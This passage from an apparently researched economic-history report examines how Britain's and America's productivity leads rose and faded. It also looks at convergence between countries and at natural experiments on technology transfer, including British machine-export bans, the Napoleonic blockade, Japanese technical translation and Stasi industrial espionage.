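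Germany followed a similar path more slowly. *Openness And Britain's Productivity Performance, 1870-1990* (Broadberry, 2001) puts German output per worker at 60 percent of the British level in 1871, 76 percent in 1911 and 74 percent in 1950. Germany still had a larger share of its workers on farms in 1950 than Britain had in 1871. In manufacturing, Broadberry and Burhop (2007) found broadly similar productivity in the two countries from 1871 to 1938, though they relied on an older index of German production. A revised index would imply a large German lead before 1914, which they considered implausible.

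These results complicate the idea that followers catch up mainly by adopting the leader's machines. Broadberry (1997), in *Anglo-German productivity differences 1870–1990*, questions whether technology transfer in manufacturing did much to help Germany close the overall productivity gap with Britain. A country can overtake another in average output per worker without gaining on it in manufacturing.

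Output per worker also depends on how much capital each worker has. Broadberry found that output per unit of labour and capital combined was still about 10 percent lower in the United States than in Britain in 1910, and that the United States was ahead by 1920. By that measure, Britain's lead in efficiency lasted about thirty years longer than its lead in output per worker.

### Did Britain's share of world output rise eightfold?

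In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher on the economics of AI, writes that Britain's share of world output increased eightfold during the industrial revolution. He adds that a similar increase would raise the United States' share from about 25 percent to about 70 percent.

Davidson appears to have multiplied the ratio of US output to output elsewhere by eight, because a share of 25 percent cannot itself rise eightfold. The United States now produces 25 units for every 75 produced elsewhere. Multiplying the 25 by eight gives 200 units against 75, or 73 percent of the total. The table applies the same calculation to Maddison's estimates of Britain's share, which peaked at about 9 percent in 1870.

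| Start year | Britain's share of world output (%) | Increase by 1870 | American share after the same increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1 | 8.2 times | 73 |
| 1600 | 1.8 | 5.0 times | 63 |
| 1700 | 2.9 | 3.1 times | 51 |
| 1820 | 5.2 | 1.7 times | 36 |

The eightfold claim holds only if the increase is measured from around 1500, more than 250 years before James Watt patented his improved steam engine. From 1700, the latest of these dates before the industrial revolution, the increase is about threefold. Britain's output rose about ninefold between 1700 and 1870, while the world's roughly tripled. British growth was slow by modern standards. In *British Economic Growth and Development*, Broadberry estimates that it averaged 0.48 percent a year per person over that period, enough to slightly more than double income per person.

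The start year matters because, in Davidson's argument about trade, a country or bloc must produce more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. An eightfold increase would take the United States well past that threshold, while a threefold one would leave it at about half. Estimates of world output in 1500 or 1700 are also largely guesswork, since few countries have usable records. Davidson could make a stronger case with manufacturing, where Bairoch estimates that Britain's share of the world total rose twelvefold, from 1.9 percent in 1750 to 22.9 percent in 1880. Even in 1880, more than three-quarters of world manufacturing took place elsewhere.

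### Why the lead shrank

Britain grew richer throughout its relative decline. Its output per person rose by 54 percent between 1870 and 1913, on Maddison's figures, and its industrial output roughly doubled between 1865–74 and 1905–13, according to the Fordham University table. But growth in income per person slowed. *The decline and fall of the British economy* (Works in Progress, 2022) puts it at about 2 percent a year for the two decades after 1851, just over 1 percent from 1873 to 1899, and 0.84 percent from 1899 to 1914.

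Between 1870 and 1913 the American population grew from 40 million to 98 million, while the British grew from 31 million to 46 million. On Maddison's figures, this difference accounts for about 60 percent of the rise in American total output relative to British, and faster growth in output per person accounts for the rest. No British policy could have produced a home market the size of the American one. Population accounts for only about a third of Germany's gain on Britain.

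The United States also had more land, coal, oil and iron ore, and fewer skilled workers. Its manufacturers therefore developed machines that saved labour but used a lot of material. Britain had the opposite mix, so its manufacturers often had good reason not to copy American methods. By 1913, ring spindles, which spun cotton continuously, made up 90 percent of American spindles but only 25 percent of British ones. The economic historian Tim Leunig found that Lancashire's older mule spinning made sense given its cheap supply of skilled spinners, who were 10 percent more productive than New England's ring spinners. This counts against the old charge that British businessmen had become complacent.

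Resources explain why American manufacturing workers produced more than British ones, but the gap was no wider in 1910 than in 1840. Resources do more to explain American growth in mining, where output per worker rose from 64 percent of the British level to 161 percent over the same period.

**Tariffs.** In 1903 British exporters faced average tariffs of 73 percent in the United States and 25 percent in Germany, while Britain charged no duty on most foreign manufactures. Tariffs probably reduced British sales, and the share of British exports going to the Empire rose from 26 percent in 1870 to 37 percent in 1913. Broadberry doubts that tariffs made Britain's rivals more efficient, because British output per worker in manufacturing kept pace with theirs. His figures for industry as a whole, which includes mining and construction, fit this less well, because German output per worker rose from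 86 percent of the British level in 1871 to 122 percent in 1911.

Free trade also helped Britain by letting it import grain and move workers into better-paid jobs. Germany's tariffs kept unproductive farms in business, and it might have overtaken Britain in output per worker sooner without that protection.

About a third of British investment went overseas between 1870 and 1914, much of it into foreign railways. Deirdre McCloskey calculated that even a perfect allocation of investment would have raised British income by only 7.3 percent over the period. That is too little to explain the change in total output, but it is about the size of the American lead in income per person in 1913 on Maddison's figures. According to Michael Edelstein, foreign assets returned 5.7 percent a year, compared with 4.6 percent for assets at home. These returns show that investors chose sensibly, but they don't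 show whether the railways they paid for helped Britain's rivals.

The timing of Britain's machinery exports does not closely match the loss of its industrial lead. Britain lifted the last of its bans on exporting machines in 1843, but its share of world manufacturing kept rising for almost forty years afterward. American manufacturing workers were already more than twice as productive as British ones before the bans ended. British machines may have mattered more to countries with little industry of their own.

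In 1870 Britain had 120 children in primary school for every 1,000 people under 20, compared with 390 in the United States and 365 in Prussia. Works in Progress rejects poor schooling as an explanation for Britain's relative economic decline, because Britain was falling behind even as its enrolment rose to 373 by the eve of the First World War. Britain also trained far more apprentices than the United States, relative to its workforce. But a worker aged 45 in 1910 had started school around 1870, so poor schooling could have held back the economy for decades after enrolment improved.

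**Chemicals and electricity.** The first synthetic dye came from a London laboratory in 1856, but by 1913 German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes. De Long's *Slouching Towards Utopia?* notes that the German company Siemens built England's first public power station in 1881, and that Germany's electrical industry was more than twice the size of Britain's just before the First World War. These industries were still too small to account for much of the change in total output before 1914. Compared with the United States, Britain was further behind in metals and machinery than in chemicals. Frankema and colleagues put British output per worker in 1910 at 38 percent of the American level in metals and machinery and 49 percent in chemicals.

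### Does spreading a technology matter more than inventing it?

Jeffrey Ding draws on the history in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* for his view that wide use of AI may matter more than breakthroughs. He argues there that historians pay too much attention to new industries such as chemicals. He thinks the United States rose because machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through many of its industries. Although Germany was stronger in science, American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could use these methods.

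The theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) defines these as technologies that keep improving, have many uses across industries, and work best once people have changed other technologies to fit them. For example, factory owners at first gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor instead of running them all from a central shaft. That change took decades, so electricity can do little to explain how the United States overtook Britain before 1910.

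Ding and Dafoe also use the theory to explain military power. The Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but Russia's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Its weak electrical industry kept its forces from making full use of these countermeasures.

The output series only partly support Ding's argument. The American gains in transport and utilities fit his emphasis on spreading new methods widely. The manufacturing figures fit less well, because the American advantage was already more than two to one in 1840, before machine tools and mechanical engineering colleges could have had much effect. Ding can reply that American manufacturing kept its lead while expanding enormously, and that it may have needed new methods to do so. Output per worker alone cannot show whether it did.

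The economic historian Alexander Field also doubts that the concept of general-purpose technologies is useful, and authors differ on which technologies qualify. Wide adoption may be partly a result of economic success, since a rich country can afford more engineers and new machines. With only a few industrial revolutions to compare, Ding has little evidence to separate the effect of diffusion from the effects of population, resources and trade.

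Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz expect general-purpose technologies to shorten military leads. They reason that these technologies should spread quickly to weaker powers because private companies develop them and the fixed costs are fairly low. The British case shows that open access does not guarantee rapid spread. British manufacturers could buy American machine tools and study American factories, but in 1910 their workers still produced only about half as much as American workers.

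## Output statistics for the American lead and the catch-up that followed

*The World Economy* (Maddison 2001) puts the American share of world output at 27 percent in 1950. Writers on American power often claim that the United States made half of the world's output in 1945, but that figure describes manufacturing, not the whole economy.

### The claim of half the world's output

David McNally, quoted in the blog post *US Militarization and GDP* (2013), says American-based manufacturing produced half of world output at the end of World War II. The historian Paul Kennedy gives a similar figure for manufacturing in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), but only a third for goods of all kinds. The manufacturing share soon fell, and Bairoch puts it at 45 percent in 1953. The diplomat George Kennan may have added to the confusion about output in 1948 by writing that the United States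 had about half of the world's wealth, which is a stock of assets such as gold, houses and machines rather than what a country makes in a year.

Nobody has a good estimate of world output in 1945, but Maddison's figures allow a rough check of whether the United States produced half of it. In 1990 prices, the United States produced about $1,645 billion in 1945, and all other countries together produced about $3,880 billion in 1950. For the American share to have been half in 1945, the rest of the world would have had to produce only 42 percent of what it produced five years later. That is hard to believe because Latin America, India, Canada and most of Africa had seen little fighting. If output outside the United States was a fifth lower in 1945 than in 1950, the American share was 35 percent; if it was a third lower, 39 percent.

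War production had also inflated the American total. Output fell by about a fifth in 1946, when the government cancelled arms orders and sent soldiers home. Part of the drop to 27 percent therefore came from the end of war production rather than from rivals catching up.

### Market exchange rates and purchasing power

Economists can add up world output by converting each currency at the market exchange rate or at purchasing power parity. A haircut in Chengdu costs less than one in Chicago, so at market rates it counts as less output. According to the World Bank's *ICP 2021*, a worldwide comparison of prices, North America's share of world output is nearly ten percentage points higher at market rates because its prices are high.

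American output in 2025 was about $31 trillion both at market exchange rates and at purchasing power parity, because purchasing power parities are measured against American prices. World output was $118 trillion at market rates and $210 trillion at purchasing power parity, according to the April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The American share was 26 percent at market rates and 15 percent at purchasing power parity.

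| Year | US share, market rates (%) | China's share, market rates (%) | US share, purchasing power (%) | China's share, purchasing power (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | no reliable estimate | no reliable estimate | 27 | 5 |
| 1960 | 40 | 4 | 24 | 5 |
| 1980 | 26 | 2 | 21 | 5 |
| 1990 | 26 | 2 | 21 | 8 |
| 2025 | 26 | 16 | 15 | 20 |

The American shares at market rates for 1960 to 1990 come from the Dupuy Institute's *U.S. versus The World (GDP)* (2018), and the purchasing-power shares for 1950 to 1990 come from Maddison's estimates. The purchasing-power shares for 2025 come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

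At market exchange rates, the American share of world output appears to have fallen by a third in the 1970s, from 39 percent in 1970 to 26 percent in 1980. Most of that drop reflects the fall of the dollar after the system of fixed exchange rates collapsed, though the Dupuy Institute attributes much of it to growth in Western Europe and Japan. Using US Department of Agriculture data that hold prices and exchange rates fixed, the economist Mark Perry found in *Chart of the Day* (2011) that the American share stayed at about 26 percent for more than forty years from 1969. In Maddison's purchasing-power estimates, the share fell by only about one percentage point during the 1970s.

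Exchange rates have also distorted recent comparisons with China. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (October 2026) puts American output for 2026 at $32.6 trillion, or 25.5 percent of the world total of $128 trillion, and China's at $21.5 trillion, or 16.8 percent. At market rates, China's output has fallen from about three-quarters of the American total in 2021 to about two-thirds. At purchasing power parity, it has risen over the same period from 24 percent above the American total to 36 percent above. China's economy grew faster than America's throughout, but American prices rose much more and the yuan lost value against the dollar.

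Market exchange rates are a better guide to what a country can buy abroad, such as oil or foreign machinery, while purchasing power is better for what it can make or hire at home, including ships and soldiers. At market rates, the United States still leads China in total output. Measured by purchasing power, its lead lasted about 125 years. The United States passed China in about 1890 on Maddison's figures, and Our World in Data's *Data update* shows China passing it again around the mid-2010s.

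China's earlier figures are uncertain. Maddison thought Chinese statisticians overstated growth, and he put it at 7.5 percent a year from 1978 to 1995 instead of the official 9.9 percent. If output grew more slowly to reach a known level, it must have started higher. He therefore put China's share of world output in 1990 at 8 percent, while the IMF's series gives about 4 percent. China's share has since grown to two and a half times Maddison's figure, or five times the IMF's.

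### Recovery from war and true catch-up

A bombed country can grow fast by repairing its railways and reopening its factories. Its engineers and managers already know how to run them, so this growth shows little about how quickly a follower can learn methods it never had. To help separate recovery from learning, the table also gives each country's position in 1913, before either world war. It uses Maddison's estimates of output per person. The figures for Germany use its present borders, and the 1913 figure for Korea covers the whole peninsula.

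| Country | Growth per person, 1950–73 (% a year) | Growth per person, 1973–98 (% a year) | 1913 (% of US level) | 1950 (% of US level) | 1973 (% of US level) | 1998 (% of US level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.5 | 2.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Germany | 5.0 | 1.6 | 69 | 41 | 72 | 65 |
| Japan | 8.1 | 2.3 | 26 | 20 | 69 | 75 |
| South Korea | 5.8 | 6.0 | 17 | 8 | 17 | 44 |
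| China | 2.9 | 5.4 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 11 |

West Germany grew at 5 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, the period Germans call their economic miracle, but by the end of it the country was only slightly closer to the American level than it had been in 1913. Japan, however, gained 49 percentage points on the United States in the same period, and only 6 of those were needed to return to its 1913 ratio. Measured against 1938, when Japan stood at about 40 percent of an American level that the Depression had lowered, about 20 points were recovery. By either comparison, more than half of Japan's gain was true catch-up.

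South Korea's output per person, as a share of the American level, was back to Korea's 1913 figure by 1973, and nearly all of its later rise was catch-up. China regained its 1913 share only in the late 1990s and has since moved well past it. In IMF figures for 2025, output per person is about a third of the American level in China and nearly three-quarters in South Korea.

Economists disagree about when post-war recovery ends. The simplest definition is that it ends when a country regains its pre-war output, which West Germany and Japan did in the mid-1950s. The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy argued that recovery lasts until output returns to the path it would have followed without the war. He thought this path depended on the skills of the workforce, which keep improving even while factories are in ruins. By his definition, recovery could explain fast growth well into the 1960s. The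 disagreement matters less for Japan, whose output ended up far above any reasonable extension of its pre-war path.

Between 1950 and 1973 the American share of world output fell by about 5 percentage points, and Japan's rose by almost the same amount, from 3 to nearly 8 percent. Western Europe's share stayed at about 26 percent, because the rest of the world was growing quickly too. From 1973 to 1998 the American share hardly changed. China's share more than doubled, but the shares that fell most were those of Western Europe and the former communist bloc. Macroscan's *A Long View of Global GDP Growth* (2008), which tabulates Maddison's figures, shows the share of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union falling from 12.8 to 5.4 percent. Most of the later American decline, to about 15 percent, came after 2000.

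The United States kept growing throughout. Its output rose about fivefold between 1950 and 1998, while the world's rose sixfold.

### Social capability

In *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986), the economist Moses Abramovitz proposed an explanation for why Japan and South Korea caught up when most poor countries did not. He began with the case for expecting followers to grow faster than leaders. When a leader replaces an old machine, the new one is better only by as much as technology has improved since the old one was installed. A follower that replaces an obsolete machine with the best available one can advance several generations at once, and the further behind the country is, the larger the possible jump.

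Abramovitz then added that a country has the strongest potential for fast growth when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". He called the second condition social capability, a term he took from the economists Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky. Social capability includes education and technical competence, as well as the banks, companies and political institutions that can organise large-scale production. It is therefore broader than absorptive capacity, which usually concerns a particular technology.

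Even a capable country may not realise its potential at once. Abramovitz listed conditions that affect the pace, including access to foreign knowledge, the ease with which workers can move between industries, and economic policies that encourage investment. His figures for 15 industrial countries show how much these conditions can change. Their output per hour averaged 77 percent of the American level in 1870, 61 percent in 1913 and 46 percent in 1950, then rose to 69 percent by 1973 and 75 percent by 1979. These countries lost ground for eighty years although they had schools and industry. Two world wars explain part of this, but the gap was already widening before 1914.

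The theory is hard to test because there is no agreed measure of social capability, and an economist can always say that a country that caught up must have had it. *Social Capability and Economic Growth* (1998), by Jonathan Temple and Paul Johnson, tests the idea using indexes of social development that Irma Adelman and Cynthia Taft Morris compiled in the early 1960s, before anyone knew which countries would succeed. The indexes predicted later growth well, and an economist who had relied on them would have been less pessimistic about East Asia. This answers the objection that the theory is circular, but the indexes combine too many features of a society to show which ones mattered.

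### Why the American technological lead rose and faded

Richard Nelson and Gavin Wright, in *The Rise and Fall of American Technological Leadership* (1992), argue that the United States had two leads after World War II, with different origins. The older lead, in mass production, dated from the late nineteenth century. It rested on cheap natural resources and the world's largest home market, which made it worth designing machines for very long production runs. It owed little to science, in which Germany was stronger before 1914.

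The newer lead was in high technology, such as electronics and aircraft. It came from heavy spending on research and universities during and after the Second World War, much of it for defence. By the mid-1960s the United States was spending nearly 3 percent of its output on research and development. It had about 65 scientists and engineers in research for every 10,000 workers, compared with about 25 in Japan.

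The American lead in mass production faded as other countries gained access to large markets and raw materials. Lower tariffs let a Japanese carmaker sell worldwide and reach a scale that had once required a home market like America's. Cheaper shipping let countries without ore or oil import both. In high technology, other rich countries trained more engineers and spent more on research, and by the late 1980s Japan had nearly as many researchers per worker as the United States.

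Nelson and Wright also argue that technology became less national. Engineers in Pittsburgh or Detroit had once learned from one another in ways that outsiders could not, because much of the knowledge was tacit. After the war, companies built factories abroad, engineers everywhere studied the same textbooks, and more of the knowledge became available to anyone with the right training, though that training still took decades to build up. This fits the Soviet experience with computers, where stolen designs were of little use to factories that could not make good parts.

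People at the time misjudged whether the American lead was growing or shrinking. In 1967 the French journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber warned in *The American Challenge* that Europe was falling irretrievably behind American companies, but Western Europe was closing the productivity gap and continued to do so for nearly thirty years. Nelson and Wright were writing when many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them, but Japanese output per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level in 1991 and then fell back.

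Europe's catch-up also reversed. According to Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer in *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (2008), output per hour in 15 European Union countries grew by 2.4 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, twice as fast as in the United States. From 1995 to 2006, annual growth was 1.5 percent in Europe and 2.3 percent in the United States. They attribute much of the difference to services such as retailing, in which American companies made better use of computers. A follower that has almost caught up can therefore fall behind again when a new technology arrives, even if it can buy that technology, as Europe could.

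### How long technologies take to arrive

National output reflects thousands of technologies, so some economists have tried to track them one by one. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, electricity, cars and mobile phones, in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. The average country adopted a technology about 45 years after its invention.

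Comin and Hobijn estimated most of these dates from the shape of each country's adoption curve, because many countries began keeping records only after a technology had arrived. Use of a new technology grows quickly at first and then more slowly. If two countries' curves have the same shape but one runs twenty years later, the later country probably adopted the technology twenty years later. Using less of the technology lowers a country's curve without shifting it later. The method depends on the assumption that the curves have a common shape.

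Adoption lags have shortened sharply, from more than a century for steam and motor ships to about 15 years for mobile phones and personal computers. The average lag fell by roughly four years with each later decade of invention. That trend cannot continue indefinitely, and lags for recent inventions may look short partly because the data omit countries that have not yet adopted them. Comin and Hobijn estimated that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

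These lags run from the date of invention, so they overstate the leader's advantage, because the leading country also needs time to put an invention to use. If the leader takes 10 years and a follower takes 25, the lead is 15 years.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, Comin and Martí Mestieri later added more technologies and separated how late a technology arrives in a country from how much the country uses it. Over two centuries, the gap in arrival dates between rich and poor countries narrowed, but the gap in intensity of use widened. Late arrival explains a significant part of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, while differences in intensity explain the divergence in the twentieth.

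This means a leader now has a harder time keeping a technology from others, but its rivals may still take decades to use it as widely. However, the finding is about poor countries in general, where low use often has little to do with the technology itself, as when a farmer can't get credit to buy a tractor.

### Do poorer countries catch up on average?

Economists usually test for convergence by comparing countries' growth with their starting incomes. In the simplest version,

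growth = a + β × ln(starting income per person)

If β is negative, poorer countries grow faster. A β of −0.02 means that the gap between two countries, measured in logarithms, shrinks by about 2 percent a year. Half of it disappears in 35 years and 90 percent in 115.

Robert Barro, in *Economic Growth in a Cross Section of Countries* (1991), found almost no relation between starting income and growth in 98 countries from 1960 to 1985. When he compared countries with similar schooling and government policies, the poorer ones grew faster, a pattern economists call conditional convergence. Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found in *Convergence* (1992) that American states converged at about 2 percent a year, and studies of other regions and of similar countries often produced rates close to that.

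Conditional convergence means that each country approaches its own long-run level, so a follower can converge without ever catching up if bad schools or institutions keep that level far below the leader's.

Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You returned to the question in *Converging to Convergence* (2021), with 25 more years of data. Without adjusting for schooling or policy, they found that incomes diverged by about 0.5 percent a year from 1985 to 1995 but converged by about 0.7 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. Growth had sped up in poor countries and slowed in rich ones. Schooling, institutions and policies had also become more alike across countries. Some of these had become less closely linked to growth, so adjusting for them now changed the results less. At 0.7 percent a year, closing half of an income gap takes about a century.

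Daron Acemoglu and Carlos Molina disputed the result in a published comment. They added country fixed effects, which allow each country its own permanent advantages or handicaps, and found no sign that convergence had sped up. But Barro warned in *Convergence and Modernisation* (2015) that fixed effects make convergence look faster than it is in short series. Acemoglu and Molina were also asking a different question, whether the underlying process had changed, which is harder to show than what Kremer and colleagues examined, whether poor countries as a group were gaining on rich ones. After 2000, poor countries were gaining.

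The gains may have depended on unusually good conditions in the 2000s, when China's demand for metals and oil raised incomes in many poor countries and trade was expanding quickly. In January 2025 the World Bank reported in *Global Economic Prospects* that since 2014 income per person had grown half a percentage point a year more slowly in developing economies other than China and India than in rich ones. A year later it found that about a quarter of developing economies were still poorer than in 2019. On this evidence, convergence outside China and India has stalled or reversed.

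The IMF has since warned that the AI boom and high energy costs are widening the divide, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). The headline figure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a few dozen large economies produce most of the world's output and would account for most of its growth even if every country grew at the same rate.

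### Why averages say little about a great-power rival

Most of these regressions give every country equal weight, so Chad counts as much as China, and a hundred small or poor countries outweigh the handful that could challenge a leader. An average lag of 45 years therefore mostly reflects countries whose governments were not trying to match anyone. It is a poor guide to how long a government would take to catch up if it put its best engineers and a large part of its budget into a single technology.

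In 1973, Soviet output per person was 36 percent of the American level, about the same as American output per person in 1923. By that measure, the Soviet Union was fifty years behind. Yet it had launched the first satellite, and its nuclear stockpile was about to overtake the American one, because it gave weapons priority over consumer goods.

China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a third of American output per person is enough to give it a larger total output at purchasing power parity. It also invests an unusually large share of its output. *The World in PPP* (2026), by the Indian prime minister's economic advisers (EAC-PM), puts China's share of world investment at almost 30 percent, up from 6.4 percent in 1992. Mazarr notes that China accounts for almost a third of world manufacturing, more than the next nine countries combined. In 2024 China's largest commercial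 shipbuilder produced more tonnage than the whole American industry had since the Second World War.

Determination and size do not guarantee success, though. The same Soviet government gave computers high priority and fell further behind. Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers, in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), found that a country's growth in one decade is a poor predictor of its growth in the next, and that very fast growers usually slow towards the world average. They warned against assuming that China would be an exception. Forecasters had made that mistake with the Soviet Union. In 1960s editions of his textbook, the economist Paul Samuelson suggested that Soviet output might overtake American output before the end of the century.

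## Natural experiments on spying, secrecy and technology transfer

Output statistics can show that Japan caught up with the rich countries, but not how much of its growth came from foreign technology, because its schools, savings and trade were changing at the same time. Case histories have a similar problem. Soviet scientists built an atomic bomb after reading stolen reports, and historians can only estimate how long the work would have taken without those reports.

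A natural experiment replaces some of that guesswork with a comparison. A blockade, a broken alliance or a factory fire may leave one group of regions or factories with a technology and a similar group without it, for reasons unrelated to how promising either group was. In the simplest design,

effect = change in the group that got the technology − change in the group that did not

A recession or reform that affected both groups equally cancels out. The estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It also usually compares parts of the follower's economy with one another, so a large effect does not necessarily mean the follower gained much on the leader.

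### Britain's bans on emigration and machine exports

Britain tried to keep its skills at home long before it industrialised. A 1719 law forbade craftsmen to emigrate to France or any other rival and penalised anyone who tried to recruit them. Parliament was worried about watchmakers and iron founders, many of whom the Scottish financier John Law had lured to France. British diplomats warned the workers of the penalties and brought many of them home, but some of Law's recruiters soon went back to France and workers began leaving again. According to a history published by Grove Atlantic, bribing a skilled worker was the best way to steal an innovation because there were few reliable textbooks.

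After 1750 foreign governments became more interested in textiles. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how John Holker, a Jacobite from near Manchester, spent decades collecting samples and recruiting English workers for the French government. Parliament responded with further laws against exporting tools and machines.

Three men show how people got around these laws. Samuel Slater had apprenticed in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machines. He sailed for the United States in 1789 without declaring his trade. His employers in Rhode Island already had copies of Arkwright's machines but could not make them work. Slater built new ones largely from memory, and by the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton by water power, nineteen years after Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, began building wool-spinning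 machines in what is now Belgium in 1799, and his son John later ran one of the largest engineering works in Europe. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, visited British mills between 1810 and 1812 and studied their power looms. By 1814 he and the mechanic Paul Moody had a power loom working in Massachusetts, when such looms were only beginning to spread in Britain.

Smugglers also shipped the machines themselves. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the enforcement, to show that the export bans became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the officials' ingenuity. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's findings, notes that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance.

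Parliament let skilled workers leave freely from 1824 but kept many of the bans on exporting machinery until 1843. For those nineteen years, a mechanic could legally go abroad and build a machine that his employer was not allowed to export. In *On the Exportation of Machinery*, Babbage objected that the ban sacrificed the makers of machines for the supposed benefit of the manufacturers who used them.

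It is hard to tell whether the laws slowed anyone down, because they applied to every foreign country, leaving no comparison group. The nineteen-year American lag in cotton spinning includes the War of Independence and a period when Americans could buy cheap British cloth. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy's study of the Philadelphia region, attributes the timing of transfers to market forces and technical constraints as well as to official efforts to help or hinder them.

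The French experience with steel suggests that a lack of practical skill could delay technology transfer longer than legal bans could. English steelmakers developed crucible steel, a very uniform steel for tools and springs, in the 1740s. French visitors described the process in the 1760s, but France had no lasting production until an English steelmaker, James Jackson, settled near Saint-Étienne in the 1810s. The bans may still have made men like Jackson rarer and more expensive to recruit.

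### French cotton spinning behind the blockade

During the Napoleonic Wars, France suddenly lost much of its access to British goods. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used this loss to test whether a follower's industry grows faster when it does not have to compete with the leader's.

British cotton yarn had normally reached France by short northern routes. War and Napoleon's ban on British trade closed many of these, so smugglers brought the yarn in through southern Europe. Getting British yarn to northern France became much more expensive, while the south lost far less of its access. Geography, rather than lobbying by mill owners, therefore determined which regions got the most protection. Juhász found that the better-protected regions added more mechanised spinning capacity during the wars.

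Regions that gained capacity because of the blockade still had more mechanised spinning decades later, and they had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not after that. In an earlier version of the study, Juhász (2014) also found that in 1850 France and Belgium, both part of the French Empire during the wars, had larger cotton-spinning industries than Continental countries outside the blockade.

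The regional comparison cannot show how much France as a whole gained, because some spinning may have moved from the south to the north. The comparison with other countries partly addresses this problem, but it covers only a few. France also kept out British yarn after 1815, so its industry never had to survive without protection. The study measures growth in French capacity, but Britain remained far ahead in cotton.

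These results partly support critics of modern export controls, since losing a foreign supply helped local producers. But China has lost access to EUV machines, whereas the French lost access only to British yarn, which they could replace because they already had spinning machines and people who could build more.

Juhász does not think her results justify infant-industry protection today. She told the American Economic Association (2017) that multinational companies can now move technology and people much more easily, so a country may be able to reach the frontier faster without protection. She also thinks the argument for protection works only for countries that are behind, since a leading industry has already had its chance to learn.

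### Japan's translated manuals

In the mid-nineteenth century, most Japanese people could not read a British engineering manual, and their language had no words for many of the parts and processes it described. The shogunate, Japan's military government, published an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862. After 1868 its successor, the Meiji government, sponsored technical writing and translation on a huge scale.

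In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) use this effort as a natural experiment to test whether countries needed technical knowledge in their own language to absorb the methods of the Industrial Revolution. They compared industries that could gain a lot from those methods with industries that could gain little. In countries and colonies with access to such written knowledge, the industries with more to gain became more competitive relative to the country's others (a shift in comparative advantage). They found no such shift elsewhere.

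In Japan the shift appeared only after the government had made large amounts of technical knowledge available in Japanese. An earlier version of *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* reports that the industries that could use Western knowledge had faster productivity growth only once Japan had as much of that knowledge in writing as Germany had in 1870. The gains seem to have required a whole technical literature rather than a few translated books.

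The timing makes it less likely that Japan's industries would have grown the same way without the manuals. Comparing industries also helps rule out general reforms as the cause, since reforms such as the end of feudal restrictions should have helped all of them. But Japan was also hiring foreign engineers, sending students abroad and building model factories. These efforts concentrated on the modern industries that had most to gain from the manuals, so some of the measured benefit of written knowledge may have come from them instead.

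### East German spying on West Germany

Most spying leaves too little evidence to measure. East Germany is an exception because the main foreign intelligence database of the Stasi, its secret police, survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses the database's records of 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants in the West.

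The database lists each item's date, source and keywords but does not contain the stolen papers. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign 151,627 of the items to 16 industrial sectors. About two-thirds of these concerned computers, electronics and office machines. Half of the informants delivered no more than four items each. The most prolific worked at the East German embassy in Washington and delivered 5,344.

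They then estimated each sector's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital:

A = Y / (K^α × L^(1−α))

Here A is productivity, Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and α, the weight given to capital, is about a third. For each sector, they compared the number of stolen items per million euros of East German output over three years with the change in the productivity gap over the next three. They allowed for patent applications in both countries, the size of the initial gap, constant differences between sectors, and events that affected every sector in a given year.

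The gap narrowed more in sectors that had recently received more stolen information. In the working paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of this information, about 1.4 items per million euros of output, reduced the logarithm of the gap by 0.069, or roughly 7 percent. The think tank ITIF (2022) cites a similar figure, 7.3 percentage points, from the published version.

But the Stasi chose where to spy, and if it concentrated on sectors that were about to catch up anyway, its spies would seem more useful than they were. To deal with this, Glitz and Meyersson made one estimate using only the information they would have expected from informants already active in 1970, whose recruitment could not have reflected later priorities. Another used informants who stopped reporting, perhaps often because they had retired or changed jobs. Both estimates were larger than the main one. Glitz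 and Meyersson also checked whether the stolen information predicted West German productivity relative to 18 other developed countries, which had not received it, and found no consistent relationship. The main result is therefore less likely to reflect only periods of unusually slow West German progress.

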